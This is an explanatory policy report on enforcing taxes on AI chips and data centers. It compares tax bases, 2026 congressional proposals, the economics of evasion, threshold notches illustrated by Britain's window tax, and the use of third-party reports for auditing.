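# Enforcing a tax on AI chips and data centers: how computing hardware could be tracked, and what intrusive methods would require

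## What taxing computing hardware means and how taxes are enforced

A tax on computing hardware is a charge on the machines that train and run artificial intelligence, or on something those machines use or produce. Virginia lawmakers have approved a tax tied to the electricity that data centers use, apparently the first of its kind in the United States, according to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026). *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists ten options for data centers and two for chips. To collect any of these taxes, an authority has to know what equipment exists, who owns it and, for some designs, how heavily it is used.

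### Chips, servers and data centers

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for data centers and for the arithmetic that AI models need, chiefly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, is the usual reference point. Although faster chips have followed, analysts still measure mixed collections of hardware in "H100-equivalents". The H100's silicon covers about eight square centimeters, and one version comes on a card 27 centimeters long that fits a standard computer slot. Gamers and designers buy related chips, called consumer graphics processors (consumer GPUs), which can also run AI models.

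Most H100s sit in servers. A typical server holds eight H100s along with ordinary processors, memory and network links. It weighs about 130 kilograms and draws up to 10 kilowatts, roughly what eight American homes use on average. Operators bolt servers into racks, and a data center is the building that houses the racks, with its power supply, cooling and network connections. The largest data centers hold hundreds of thousands of chips.

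People in the industry use "compute" both for the capacity of this equipment and for the work it does. They count the work in FLOP, or floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. An H100 can perform about 10^15 of them a second at a precision common in AI training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so an H100 might average 40% of its maximum. At that rate, it would perform about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day, and its share of the server's electricity would be at most 30 kilowatt-hours, excluding cooling.

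Electricity use is only a rough measure of how much computing a chip does, because newer chips do more operations per kilowatt-hour and idle chips still draw power. Customers mostly pay by the token (a short piece of text or other data that a model reads or produces), but a token from a large model takes far more operations than one from a small model. The choice of tax base, meaning what the law taxes, therefore determines what someone has to count. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, separate taxes on owning compute from taxes on using it. Taxing ownership requires an inventory on a given date, while taxing use requires records for the whole year.

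### What the tax is for

The most common reason for proposing a tax on computing hardware is to raise revenue. About three-quarters of US federal revenue comes from taxes on labor, according to Ramzanali, so a shift of income from workers to the owners of machines would leave the government with less to tax. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that the most a labor tax can raise, as a share of output, is (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)), where α is capital's share of national income and ε measures how strongly people's working hours respond to pay. With ε at 0.5, that maximum is 46% of output when capital's share is 40%, and 18% when it is 80%. They would still rather tax AI services at the final sale while humans do most of the consuming, because a tax on the machines themselves discourages investment. The tax authority would then mostly monitor sellers, who already handle sales taxes, and would have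 less need to find hardware.

A second motive is the cost data centers impose on their neighbors. Faivre and Cen report that the utility AEP Ohio told households to expect a $27 increase in their electricity bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centers. Others want a tax to slow AI development. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, point out that this aim conflicts with raising revenue, because a tax that sharply reduces the use of AI shrinks its own base, while one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow development.

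How complete enforcement must be also depends on the tax's aim. If the aim is to raise revenue, missing one chip in ten loses roughly a tenth of it, which is a tolerable loss. If the aim is to pay for a strained local grid, the tax mainly needs to cover large buildings, whose electricity use the utility already meters, and missing a few office servers matters little. Slowing AI development requires the most complete enforcement, because developers can shift work onto untaxed machines. If the missing tenth belongs to the developers the tax was meant to restrain, the policy has failed even if it raises most of the expected revenue.

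### The five steps

Enforcing any tax takes five steps. The legislature defines what is taxed. The tax authority then identifies the owner, obtains a declaration, checks it, and collects the money, with a penalty if the declaration was wrong.

It can be hard to decide who should owe a tax on computing hardware. For example, a bank might finance 8,000 chips owned by a special-purpose company and housed in a landlord's building, where a cloud company operates them and rents them by the hour to an AI developer in another state. Any of the five could plausibly owe the tax. Faivre and Cen distinguish the taxpayer, who is legally liable for the tax, from the remitter, who must hand over the money. A legislature could make the developer liable and have the cloud company collect the tax, much as shops collect sales tax from customers. The economic burden may fall on a different party again if the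 cloud company raises its prices. Enforcement usually works best against a party that is easy to find, keeps good records and has money.

Enforcing a tax depends mostly on what taxpayers declare and how the authority checks it. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) projected that people and firms failed to pay $696 billion of tax on time for 2022, according to Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*. People who filed no return accounted for $63 billion of this, and people who reported the right amount but did not pay it on time accounted for $94 billion. The remaining $539 billion, more than three-quarters, came from returns that were filed on time but understated the tax. A hardware tax might split differently, since a company that has never registered its chips may not file a return at all. But the figures suggest that an authority can receive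 nearly all its returns and still lose a great deal of money because some of them understate the tax.

A tax authority can lose revenue to evasion, which is illegal, or to avoidance, which is legal. An owner who has 1,000 chips but declares 900 is evading the tax. An owner who moves 100 chips to a country without the tax, or divides them among subsidiaries so that each stays under an exemption threshold, is avoiding it, if the law permits the arrangement. As Sandmo explains in *An Evasive Topic*, avoiders have to report their transactions openly to benefit from the rule, while evaders have to hide them. Better tracking catches evaders but does little about avoidance, which has to be addressed by drafting the statute better.

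### When evasion pays

The standard economic account of tax evasion dates from 1972, when Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo modelled it as a gamble. Sandmo compares the taxpayer to an investor deciding how to divide money between a safe asset and a risky one. Declared income is the safe asset because the taxpayer knows how it will be taxed. Undeclared income is the risky asset because it escapes tax if the authority misses it but is taxed at a higher rate than normal if the authority finds it.

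The same reasoning works for chips. Suppose an owner leaves some off the return and so evades an amount of tax T. With probability p the authority finds out, and the owner must then pay T plus a penalty of f times T. Compared with honesty, the owner gains T if the chips stay hidden and loses fT if they do not. A risk-neutral owner, one who cares only about the average outcome, will evade when

(1 − p)T − pfT > 0, that is, when p < 1/(1 + f).

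The amount of tax cancels out. Only the chance of detection and the size of the penalty matter.

Under the United States Code's *Accuracy-Related and Fraud Penalties* (2021), a taxpayer owes an extra 20% of an underpayment that results from negligence, and an extra 75% of one that results from fraud. Both penalties remain in the IRS's staff handbook, *Return Related Penalties* (2026). With a 20% penalty, evasion saves money on average whenever the chance of detection is below 83%. With a 75% penalty, that threshold falls to 57%. Hiding chips on purpose is fraud, so the 57% threshold applies if the authority can prove intent, but the threshold is 83% if it can show only negligence.

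If an owner hides chips on which $100,000 of tax is due, and has a 10% chance of being caught and owing the tax plus a $75,000 fraud penalty, the owner saves an average of $90,000 in tax and loses an average of $7,500 in penalties. On average, the owner ends up $82,500 better off than by paying the tax.

The actual chance of being caught is far below these thresholds. Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2007), in *Why do people pay taxes*, put the average chance of an audit at between 1% and 3%. To deter a risk-neutral evader, the penalty would have to exceed 32 times the tax at 3% and 99 times at 1%. Audits can also miss evasion. If auditors visit one owner in twenty and find the hidden chips half the time, the chance of detection, p, is 2.5%. Sandmo shows that risk aversion makes taxpayers hide less but doesn't change the threshold for evading at all.

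Most tax is paid, even though this reasoning implies that nearly everyone should cheat. Johnson describes a projection that taxpayers paid 85% of what they owed for 2022 voluntarily and on time. The IRS expects late payments and enforcement to raise that share to 86.9%. Both figures are extrapolated from audits from 2014 to 2016, so they reflect taxpayers' usual compliance more than their compliance in 2022.

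Sandmo offers several explanations. People may think an audit is much more likely than it is, and they act on that belief. Employers in most Western countries report wages directly to the tax authority, so a wage earner's chance of detection is close to 100%, whatever the audit rate. Some people fear the disgrace of being caught. Others feel bad about cheating, which in the model works like an additional tax on evasion, so they evade only if the gain outweighs the discomfort.

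It is hard to say how far this applies to chips. Chips have no equivalent of an employer who reports wages, so a tax authority would receive reports from third parties only if the law required them, and such reports are among its strongest tools. Shame and conscience influence individuals, but the owners of AI chips are mostly companies, which could make compliance either higher or lower. A finance director who signs a false return takes a personal risk for a saving that goes largely to shareholders, so evasion is not worth it for the director even when it benefits the firm.

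Under the same part of the United States Code, the 20% and 75% penalties apply only if the taxpayer has filed a return, so an owner who never files is subject only to other penalties. Neither applies if the taxpayer had reasonable cause and acted in good faith.

The simple formula also leaves out the cost of hiding chips. A single card costs nothing to conceal, but concealing 10,000 chips means disguising a building, a cooling plant and more than 10 megawatts of electricity demand, and employing staff who might talk. Including this cost in the owner's calculation makes evasion look much less attractive at large scale, even with few audits.

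### Why hardware is hard to watch

Tax authorities are used to property that stays in one place, such as a house, which has an address and a registered owner and can be seen from the street by an assessor. An H100 card has sold for tens of thousands of dollars, yet it weighs under two kilograms and fits in hand luggage. Its first buyer may resell it after a few years, and a register that recorded only the original sale would then list the wrong owner.

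The same chip can train a language model, simulate weather or render a film, and an inspector cannot tell which by looking at it. This doesn't matter for a tax on all AI chips, but a tax on AI use has to separate AI work from other work. Faivre and Cen give the example of search engine results that later become training data, where it is unclear whether the electricity that produced them was AI-related.

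The user also doesn't have to be near the machine. A company in one country can own chips in a second and rent them over the internet to a customer in a third, so three tax authorities may each have only part of the information. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose taxing tokens where customers use them, with cloud companies keeping the records. They list self-hosting, where an organization runs a model on its own hardware without a cloud company, as a problem for further research.

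### Tools from another trade

Most methods for tracking AI chips come from work on export controls or on verifying AI treaties. People working on export controls, such as the US rules that restrict sales of advanced chips to China, want to know whether a chip has reached a forbidden country or buyer. Those working on treaties study how governments could verify limits on AI development, as inspectors verify nuclear agreements. A tax authority can use methods from both fields, but it needs them to do something different.

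A tax can tolerate more evasion than a treaty can. One hidden data center might be enough to break a treaty, but the US tax system still functions even though it never collects about 13% of what people owe, according to a projection Johnson cites. A method that reliably finds 90% of chips could therefore be excellent for collecting a tax even if it were useless for verifying a treaty. If the tax is meant to slow AI down, though, enforcing it becomes more like verifying a treaty.

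In another respect the tax authority's job is harder. An export-control officer often only has to determine whether a chip is where its license allows it to be. A tax authority has to calculate an amount, which may depend on how many chips there were, for how many months, and what they were worth or how heavily they were used. But the authority may estimate. The audit procedure that Irwin and colleagues propose begins with a count of tokens from outside the AI company's systems. If that fails, the auditor applies a standard rate based on average use, and examines the model's internal workings only if that fails too. Applying a standard rate makes sense for a tax, but would make very little sense in arms control, where an inspector can't settle a dispute by assuming an average number of warheads.

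A tax authority deals mostly with lawful owners who keep accounts, answer letters and want to stay in business, whereas treaty inspectors and customs investigators have to plan for hostile governments and professional smugglers. The tax authority will therefore often get the information it needs from invoices and electricity bills. It also has greater obligations to those owners. The IRS handbook requires staff to treat similar cases alike and to let taxpayers give their side before a penalty becomes final. Adam Smith, whom Sandmo quotes, counted "the frequent visits, and the odious examination of the tax-gatherers" among the harms of a bad tax, and honest owners are subjected to them too.

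## What exactly is taxed: chips, power, operations or tokens

A legislature that wants to tax computing hardware can choose a tax base that is visible from outside a data center, or one that follows AI work more closely but has to be checked by going through the owner's records or into the machines. Two English taxes differed in a similar way. Collectors of the hearth tax, which began in 1662, had to enter people's homes to count the fireplaces, and householders resented it. The window tax of 1696 was less intrusive because assessors could count windows from the street, as Oates and Schwab explain in *The Window Tax* (2015).

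### One site, eight possible tax bases

Suppose a company owns 10,000 H100-equivalents at one site, which draws 10 megawatts at full load, or 1 kilowatt per chip. H100 servers would draw somewhat more than this at full load, and newer chips would draw less for the same capacity. Suppose also that the equipment cost $300 million, and that the company rents out four-fifths of the available chip-hours at $2 each. The table shows what a tax authority would have to verify under each tax base, and the size of that base at this site.

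| Tax base | What the authority has to verify | Amount at the example site |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | How many there are, and which models | 10,000 |
| Value of chips | The same, plus purchase prices and ages | $300 million when new |
| Rated capacity | The number of each model, and its maximum speed | 10^19 operations a second |
| Megawatts | The size of the electrical connection, or the highest load | 10 megawatts |
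| Kilowatt-hours | Meter readings, including power generated on site | 87.6 million a year at full load |
| FLOP performed | A record of each chip's work | About 1.3 × 10^26 a year at 40% of maximum speed |
| Tokens sold | Billing records, and which model produced the tokens | Depends on the model |
| Revenue | Sales, including sales to related companies | About $140 million a year |

Even counting chips is difficult, because processors vary so much in size. Nvidia's B200 joins two large pieces of silicon in one package, and Cerebras, a rival, sells a processor as wide as a dinner plate. A flat tax per chip would be the same for each of them as for an H100. Taxing rated capacity would avoid this problem, but a chip has several rated speeds, depending on the precision of the arithmetic, so the law would have to specify which one to use.

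Companies already count tokens and revenue. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, pointed out in The American Prospect that AI companies track usage to bill their largest customers. Hardly anyone bills by the FLOP, so a tax on operations would require new records. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on AI businesses with gross receipts above $200 million. His bill's definition of AI services depends on how much computing power went into training the model, according to Thomson Reuters, so the authority would need one figure for operations per model rather than a running count.

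### Taxing ownership and taxing use

Korinek and Lockwood distinguish owning compute from using it. Under that distinction, the first four bases in the table are stocks (what an owner has) and the last four are flows (what the hardware uses, does or earns over a year).

A token tax would distort businesses' production choices if it also applied to the tokens they use to make other products. Korinek and Lockwood, who prefer to tax AI services at the final sale, would therefore exempt business customers, as a value-added tax does.

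Such an exemption would make the tax harder to check. Sellers would have to establish whether each customer is a business or a household, and households would have a reason to pose as businesses. Korinek and Lockwood advise exempting AI development from a tax on compute. That exemption would be even harder to verify, because an inventory does not show what the chips were used for.

A tax on chip ownership also needs an assessment date. If the authority assesses equipment on January 1, an owner can lower its tax bill by shipping chips to another state in December. A tax on the electricity used over the year avoids this problem, but it collects much less from idle chips, which an ownership tax charges in full.

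Ramzanali also lists a tariff or export fee on AI chips. Customs officers would have to check the charge only once, when the chip crosses the border, and the authority would not have to track the chip afterwards.

### The 2026 federal proposals

The *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill from Democratic congresswoman Andrea Salinas of Oregon, would tax data centers 1 cent for every kilowatt-hour of electricity they use. It defines a data center as any facility that "primarily contains" equipment for processing, storing or transmitting digital information and has a maximum rated power capacity or peak load above 1 megawatt. The definition isn't limited to AI, so a bank's data center above that size would owe the tax too. Salinas said in a press release carried by Capitol Releases that the tax covers electricity generated on site as well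 as power from the grid. She expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, as Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. At 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, that implies 176 billion taxable kilowatt-hours a year.

The text imposes the tax "on each data center" but does not specify whether the owner, the operator or the landlord must pay it, so whoever sends out the bills could not tell from the text whom to charge.

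Casar's bill, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would tax what AI companies sell. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports that a company would owe either 2% of the value of its tokens or 3% of its revenue from AI services and certain deals with affiliated companies, whichever is more. These starting rates would rise with unemployment. They apply while the U-4 unemployment rate, which includes people who have given up looking for work, is 5% or less, according to PRIA's bill-tracking entry, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*. Linking the rate to unemployment creates no enforcement problem, since the government publishes the figure.

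At the starting rates of 3% of revenue and 2% of token value, the token calculation matters only when revenue falls below two-thirds of the tokens' market value, for instance because the company gives a chatbot away. For most sellers, the "token tax" would be a revenue tax, with the token calculation as a safeguard against artificially low prices. The strength of that safeguard depends on the drafting. PRIA's summary refers to the market value of tokens processed, whereas the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) refers to tokens that companies sell. If free tokens do not count as sold, the safeguard would not cover free chatbots, where it is most useful.

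The bill treats open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them, differently. According to Casar's office, the company deploying such a model would owe the tax if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. An auditor would then have to work out why a company employs fewer people than it used to, which can't be determined from meters or invoices.

Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, would tax data center revenue. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), a white paper rather than a bill, outlines a tax on the gross receipts of data center operators at "a low single-digit rate". It defines the operator as whoever runs the facility and can sell its services, even if someone else owns the building. Salinas's bill leaves this point open.

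With a tax on receipts, auditors don't have to check expenses, as they do with a tax on profit. But a tax on receipts ignores how much a company can afford to pay. Michel (2026), in *Senator Wyden's AI Tax*, models a data center with $220 million in revenue and a 15% profit margin. A 3% tax on receipts would cost it $6.6 million, a fifth of its profit.

A tax on receipts would miss a company that runs its own AI service in its own data center, because the data center makes no sale. Wyden's staff would therefore set minimum receipts based on costs. They would add up part of the cost of the buildings and equipment, along with rent, wages and electricity, and then add a profit markup. If the example site's costs came to $80 million and the markup were 25%, it would owe tax on at least $100 million, even if its owner reported charging itself less. The rule would apply to data centers that the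 very largest operators own, lease or operate, perhaps those with more than $25 billion of data center assets. It would also apply where a customer that spends at least $2 billion a year on such services takes more than half of a site's output. Auditors would again have to check expenses at these sites, but they would be looking for understated costs rather than the overstated costs that companies use to reduce a profit tax.

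None of these proposals is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* (2026) lists Salinas's bill as referred to three House committees on August 13. Casar's went to two committees on August 6. Both will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, though their sponsors can reintroduce them. On October 23, Wyden followed the white paper with the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). Bramwell's *Sen. Ron Wyden Pushes Bills to Tax Data Centers, Aid Displaced Workers* (2026) reports that one of those proposals again combines an excise tax on data centers with the loss of certain tax breaks.

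### What the base does to evasion

At full load, the example site would owe $876,000 a year in electricity tax under Salinas's bill. Some counties already tax equipment by value. Henrico County, Virginia, raised its rate for data center computers in 2025 from $0.40 to $2.60 per $100 of assessed value, according to the AI Now Institute's *Institute Aggressive Taxation on Hyperscaler Data Centers*. At that rate, the example site would owe $7.8 million in its first year, almost nine times the electricity tax. The gap would narrow as the equipment lost value. If the assessed value fell in equal steps over five years, the equipment tax would total $23.4 million and the electricity tax $4.4 million. A 3% tax on the site's revenue would be about $4.2 million a year.

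An owner has more to gain from evading the equipment tax than the electricity tax. Leaving one chip off the return saves $780 of equipment tax in the first year, while hiding its electricity use saves $88. The earlier example assumed a 2.5% chance of detection and a 75% fraud penalty. If concealment also costs $200 per chip each year for separate premises and false paperwork, hiding a chip from the equipment tax gains the owner about $550 on average, while hiding it from the electricity tax loses more than $100.

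The electricity tax is also easier to check, because the meter is usually read by a utility with no stake in the tax. A tax on the value of equipment offers more ways to cheat. An owner could declare all 10,000 chips but value them at $20,000 each instead of $30,000, saving $2.6 million in tax. An inspector could not detect this by counting the chips.

But part of the electricity tax's advantage comes from its low rate. To raise $7.8 million from the example site, the rate would have to be 8.9 cents per kilowatt-hour, about what many American factories pay for the power itself. Owners would then have a much stronger reason to generate their own electricity and underreport it, and no utility would have a meter reading to check their reports against.

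### Which chips count

A tax on AI chips would have to define which chips count, and gaming GPUs would be hard to classify. Britain's window tax had the same problem because Parliament never clearly defined a window. In 1848 a Cambridge professor paid the tax on a hole in the wall of a coal cellar, and taxpayers were still asking for clarification in 1850, a year before Parliament repealed the tax.

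US export rules distinguish gaming chips from data center chips partly by whether the maker "designed or marketed" them for data centers. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a study by the think tank IAPS, describes reports of Chinese workshops refitting gaming cards with better memory or a different shape to suit AI work or data centers. If a tax used the same test, an owner could fill racks with thousands of gaming cards and owe nothing. If it covered every chip above a certain speed, it would also apply to fast gaming cards in people's homes. Taxing any GPU in a data center would avoid both problems, but someone would have to check which chips were in the racks.

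Taxing by value would only partly close the gap. IAPS estimated that high-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data center GPUs and deliver three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar. An owner could therefore match the example site's theoretical speed with $50 million to $100 million of gaming cards and owe $1.3 million to $2.6 million instead of $7.8 million. The saving would be smaller in practice because gaming cards are considerably slower at training large models. An electricity tax avoids this problem because it charges the same per kilowatt-hour whichever chip uses the power.

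Chip makers can also design around a definition. When the United States restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022, its limits covered both computing speed and the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, which computed as fast as the restricted A100 but had links of 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, which put it outside the rule. A year later the government dropped the link-speed test. IAPS considers it very hard to write a technical definition that chip designers cannot get around, and it recommends keeping the "designed or marketed" test for now.

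An export ban closes a whole market, so it gives a chip maker a stronger reason to redesign a product than a tax would. But an equipment tax at Henrico's rate would still cost the owner of a $30,000 chip about $2,300 over five years. On a million chips that is $2.3 billion, which would pay for a lot of redesign work. A tax that rises steadily with a chip's value or speed gives designers much less reason to alter a chip than one that starts at a fixed limit, which they can design the chip to stay under.

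### Which buildings count

Salinas's definition depends on what a facility "primarily contains", but the bill doesn't say whether to measure this by floor space, value or electricity. A car factory with a 2-megawatt server room would presumably escape the tax. An operator might also escape it by putting the same servers in a large warehouse and renting out the rest of the space for furniture storage. Householders used a similar trick under the window tax, which exempted industrial buildings, by storing a few sacks of grain in a room where they lived. Wyden's white paper deals with the problem by including data centers within a larger structure.

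Wyden's staff would exempt "internet infrastructure", small corporate IT departments and small local operators that don't sell to the largest cloud companies. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, object that the white paper does not define "internet infrastructure" or the small local operators. Each exemption also adds a fact for the authority to check. To verify the reduction for equipment that predates 2024, for example, an auditor would need the date and cost of everything in the building. A data center with $1 million of equipment from 2023 and $4 million from 2025 would get 20% off its tax, unless it belonged to one of the largest companies. Since the calculation uses original cost, servers from 2023 that are now nearly worthless would count at full price, which would give owners a reason to keep them plugged in.

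A law that singles out AI has to deal with buildings that do several kinds of work. Senator Mark Warner has introduced a bill that would deny data centers an immediate tax write-off for equipment if they are used "at least 20 percent" for AI. Lautz and colleagues note that the bill does not explain how to determine the 20%. If AI servers were 15% of the machines in a building but drew 30% of its power, the building would be above the threshold only when measured by power. To estimate what the bill would raise, Lautz and colleagues had to guess what share of data centers would meet the threshold, and they tried 35%, 50% and 70%. They also varied their assumptions about green-building exemptions and the amount of investment affected, and their estimates ranged from $17.5 billion to $46.6 billion over ten years.

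A tax on kilowatt-hours also has to define which energy counts. Salinas would count the electricity a data center uses. S. 4213, another bill before the U.S. Congress, defines energy use as electricity and all other energy consumed on site. The difference is large for a data center with its own gas turbines, which typically burn two or three kilowatt-hours' worth of gas for each kilowatt-hour of electricity. For such a data center, the first definition requires a meter on the generator's output, and the second requires the gas bill.

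### Thresholds and splitting

Under Salinas's bill, the example site could avoid the tax if its owner reorganized it as ten facilities of exactly 1 megawatt each, because none would exceed the threshold. The bill doesn't define "facility", and it has no rule for combining neighboring sites under common ownership. If separate companies and meters were enough, the owner would save $876,000 a year in exchange for some legal fees. Splitting the site would probably cost more than it saved if the law required separate buildings and grid connections. Larger sites would have more tax to avoid. Techstrong IT puts the tax on a 1-gigawatt facility at $87.6 million a year.

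The threshold also creates a notch, a point at which a small change in behavior produces a jump in the total tax. A facility of exactly 1 megawatt owes nothing, while one of 1.05 megawatts at full load owes about $92,000, because the tax applies to all its electricity, not only the part above the threshold. Removing 50 chips would save the owner $1,840 per chip, 21 times the ordinary tax on a chip's power. Running the machines below capacity would not exempt the facility, because a facility with a rated capacity above 1 megawatt is taxed even if its peak load stays lower.

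The window tax shows how strongly people respond to notches. From 1747 a house with nine windows or fewer paid nothing, while one with ten paid 6 pence on every window. The tenth window therefore cost 5 shillings a year, when average annual income was a little under £20. The rate per window rose again at 15 windows and at 20. Oates and Schwab collected tax records for 496 houses from 1747 to 1757, mostly in the market town of Ludlow. Of those houses, 18.8% had nine windows, but only 4.2% had eight and 4.2% had ten. There were similar spikes at 14 and 19. Tests in an earlier version of the study, Schwab and Oates's *The Window Tax* (2014), showed that if houses with eight, nine and ten windows had been equally common, a result this uneven would have occurred by chance less than once in a thousand times.

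In 1761 Parliament extended the tax to houses with eight or nine windows. In a sample of 170 houses from the next few years, 27.4% had seven windows, compared with 3.0% in the earlier sample. The samples come from different parts of England, so local building styles could explain some of the difference, but they are unlikely to explain why the spike moved to seven windows, just below the new threshold.

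Tax records list only the windows assessors counted, so it is hard to tell avoidance from evasion. Before 1747 householders commonly boarded up windows until the collector had gone. Parliament then set a fine of 20 shillings for each window reopened without notice, 20 to 40 times the tax on it. Oates and Schwab think this made the later records reasonably accurate. If so, most of the bunching reflects windows that really were missing.

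People did this even though they valued their windows. Oates and Schwab estimate that a 10% rise in the price of a window would have reduced the number people wanted by only 1.5%. Yet in their simulation of the tax, about 30% of households gave up windows to get just below a threshold. Data center operators may well respond more strongly, since they can choose a new building's size before they order the equipment.

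Congress could remove the notch by taxing only the electricity above the first megawatt. A facility of 1.05 megawatts would then owe about $4,400, and the owner would gain little by removing 50 chips. Splitting a facility would still reduce the tax, because each new facility would get its own untaxed megawatt. To prevent that, the rule would have to combine related sites. Wyden's staff do this in their minimum on receipts, where the $25 billion test counts all of an operator's data center assets, wherever they are. Their rule for large customers is easier to avoid, because a customer could take 49% of the output at each of several sites without reaching half at any of them.

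The window tax also had a rule for combining dwellings, under which assessors treated a large tenement as a single house and charged the landlord for all its windows. Dividing the building into small flats therefore saved nothing, so landlords bricked up windows instead. In 1781 a doctor in Carlisle traced a typhus epidemic to one such building. A data center operator who could no longer split a site on paper could likewise lower its tax only by using less electricity, which would serve the tax's purpose if that purpose is to relieve a strained grid.

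## Returns, audits and reports from third parties

The least intrusive way to enforce a hardware tax is to have owners file returns and compare them with reports from others who dealt with the same equipment. Nobody has to enter a data center. If a server maker reports that it delivered 1,000 chips to a company in March, and the company declares 900 the following January, the tax authority writes to ask about the other 100. The company may have sold them or moved them to another state, which an invoice or shipping record would show. If the company can't account for them, the authority bills it for the tax on them or opens an audit. The IRS already checks wages and bank interest this way, using computers to compare each return with reports from employers and banks.

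### What outside reports do to evasion

The best-known evidence comes from Denmark. Kleven, Knudsen, Kreiner and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, worked with the tax authority on a sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. They chose half at random for a thorough audit of their 2006 returns and did not audit the other half, whatever their returns contained. The next year, they sent letters telling some employees in the sample that they would certainly be audited and others that they had a 50% chance of being audited. A comparison group received no letter.

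Employers, banks and other third parties reported about 95% of the income in the sample to the authority. Auditors found that people had evaded tax on about 0.3% of that income, compared with about 42% of the income that only the taxpayer reported. People declared more the year after an audit, and warning letters also made them declare more, but in both cases the increase came from self-reported income. Personal traits such as sex, marriage and church membership explained little of who cheated, compared with whether a person had income that nobody else reported.

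American figures show a similar pattern. The IRS's latest rates rest on the same audits as its projections for 2022.

| What others report to the IRS | Typical income | Share misreported |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly everything, and the payer withholds tax | Wages | 1% |
| Nearly everything, without withholding | Interest, dividends, pensions | 6% |
| Part of it | Capital gains, partnership income | 15% |
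| Little or nothing | Profits of people who run their own business | 55% |

The seller could collect a hardware tax at the point of sale, which would be the equivalent of withholding. This method suits a one-time charge better than an annual one.

### How far this carries over to chips

The Danish researchers randomized audits and letters but not which income third parties reported, so the gap between 0.3% and 42% partly reflects differences between kinds of income. The lack of an employer's report is only one of several reasons a plumber's cash jobs are easier to hide than a salary. Still, the gap is so wide that third-party reporting very probably accounts for much of it.

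Third-party reports are harder to use for equipment than for wages. An employer's report covers the same year as the employee's return, but a seller reports a chip's sale only once, and the chip may run for six years. By the third year the buyer may have sold it or thrown it away. A tax authority with only sales reports would send many letters to former owners and none to the people who bought the chips from them. It would also need reports of resales, or yearly reports from someone who still deals with the owner, such as a lender.

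Companies also respond to matching differently from wage earners. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) studied firms in Ecuador after the tax authority told them that their declared revenue was lower than third parties had reported. Many firms amended their returns to declare more revenue, but they also raised their declared costs by 96 cents for each extra dollar of revenue, so the authority collected little more tax. Similarly, a chip owner whose declared number of chips has to match the seller's report could still claim that 100 of them broke, or that they are older than they are.

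Owners will also often know which of their chips someone else has reported. Suppose sellers report 90% of all chips and the authority follows up every mismatch. The average chance of detection would then be about 90%, well above the 57% at which evasion stops being profitable under the federal fraud penalty. But an owner who knows which chips were not reported will hide only those, and the chance of detection for those chips may still be 2.5%.

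### Who could report

Sellers have the most information, including the buyer's name, the chip's model and serial number, the price and the delivery address. Their reports could expose an owner who declares $30,000 chips at $20,000 each. Many of Nvidia's chips go to server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, so the reporting duty would have to fall on whoever sells to the final user. Otherwise, the records would list the server makers as the chips' owners. A registry that follows each chip after that sale would be more ambitious.

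Importers already declare the value and type of their goods to customs. But the declarations often name a distributor rather than the chips' final owner, and the product codes group AI servers with other computers, so customs data may be most useful for checking totals. If a country imported a million AI chips over several years and exported few, but its tax returns listed only 700,000, the tax authority would know that many chips were missing from the returns, though not who owned them.

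Lenders and leasing companies track individual machines because they may have to repossess them. In 2023 the cloud company CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion with Nvidia chips as collateral. American lenders usually file a public notice of their claim on the collateral, which names the borrower and describes the assets, although some notices just list "all assets". Insurers hold lists of equipment by address and replacement cost. But the largest technology companies can bear many of their own losses, so an insurer may know little about their hardware.

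A utility knows how much power a site draws and who pays the bill. It may also know how much power the site expects to draw in future years. Faivre and Cen describe an Ohio rule under which large data centers must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they contract for, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Such a contract gives the authority an early estimate of a site's size. If the owner of the 10-megawatt example site declared 4,000 chips, an auditor could ask what was using the rest of the power. It might be ordinary servers, which don't count as AI chips.

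Under a tax on ownership, cloud providers would be taxpayers because they own so much of the hardware, and the government would check their reports against those of other companies. They could also report customers who keep their own servers in the providers' buildings. Under a tax on use, they could report how much computing each customer rented or help check an AI company's token counts, within constitutional limits on what a government may demand from them.

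### Reports that pull in opposite directions

A report is more believable when lying in it would cost the owner money. A borrower wants its lender to think it has plenty of chips, and a company that tells its insurer it has 900 chips can't collect on 1,000 after a fire. So an auditor who finds 1,000 chips in the loan papers and 900 on the tax return has good reason to trust the loan papers.

Income tax provides a similar check. An American company can generally deduct the full cost of new computer equipment in the first year. At the federal rate of 21%, deducting a $30,000 chip saves a profitable company $6,300. A company that left the chip out of its accounts to avoid a few thousand dollars of hardware tax would lose that deduction. It would do better to report the chip on its income tax return and omit it from its hardware return, but an auditor who asks for both will notice the difference.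 The check is weaker for companies with losses, which have no immediate use for the deduction. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax.

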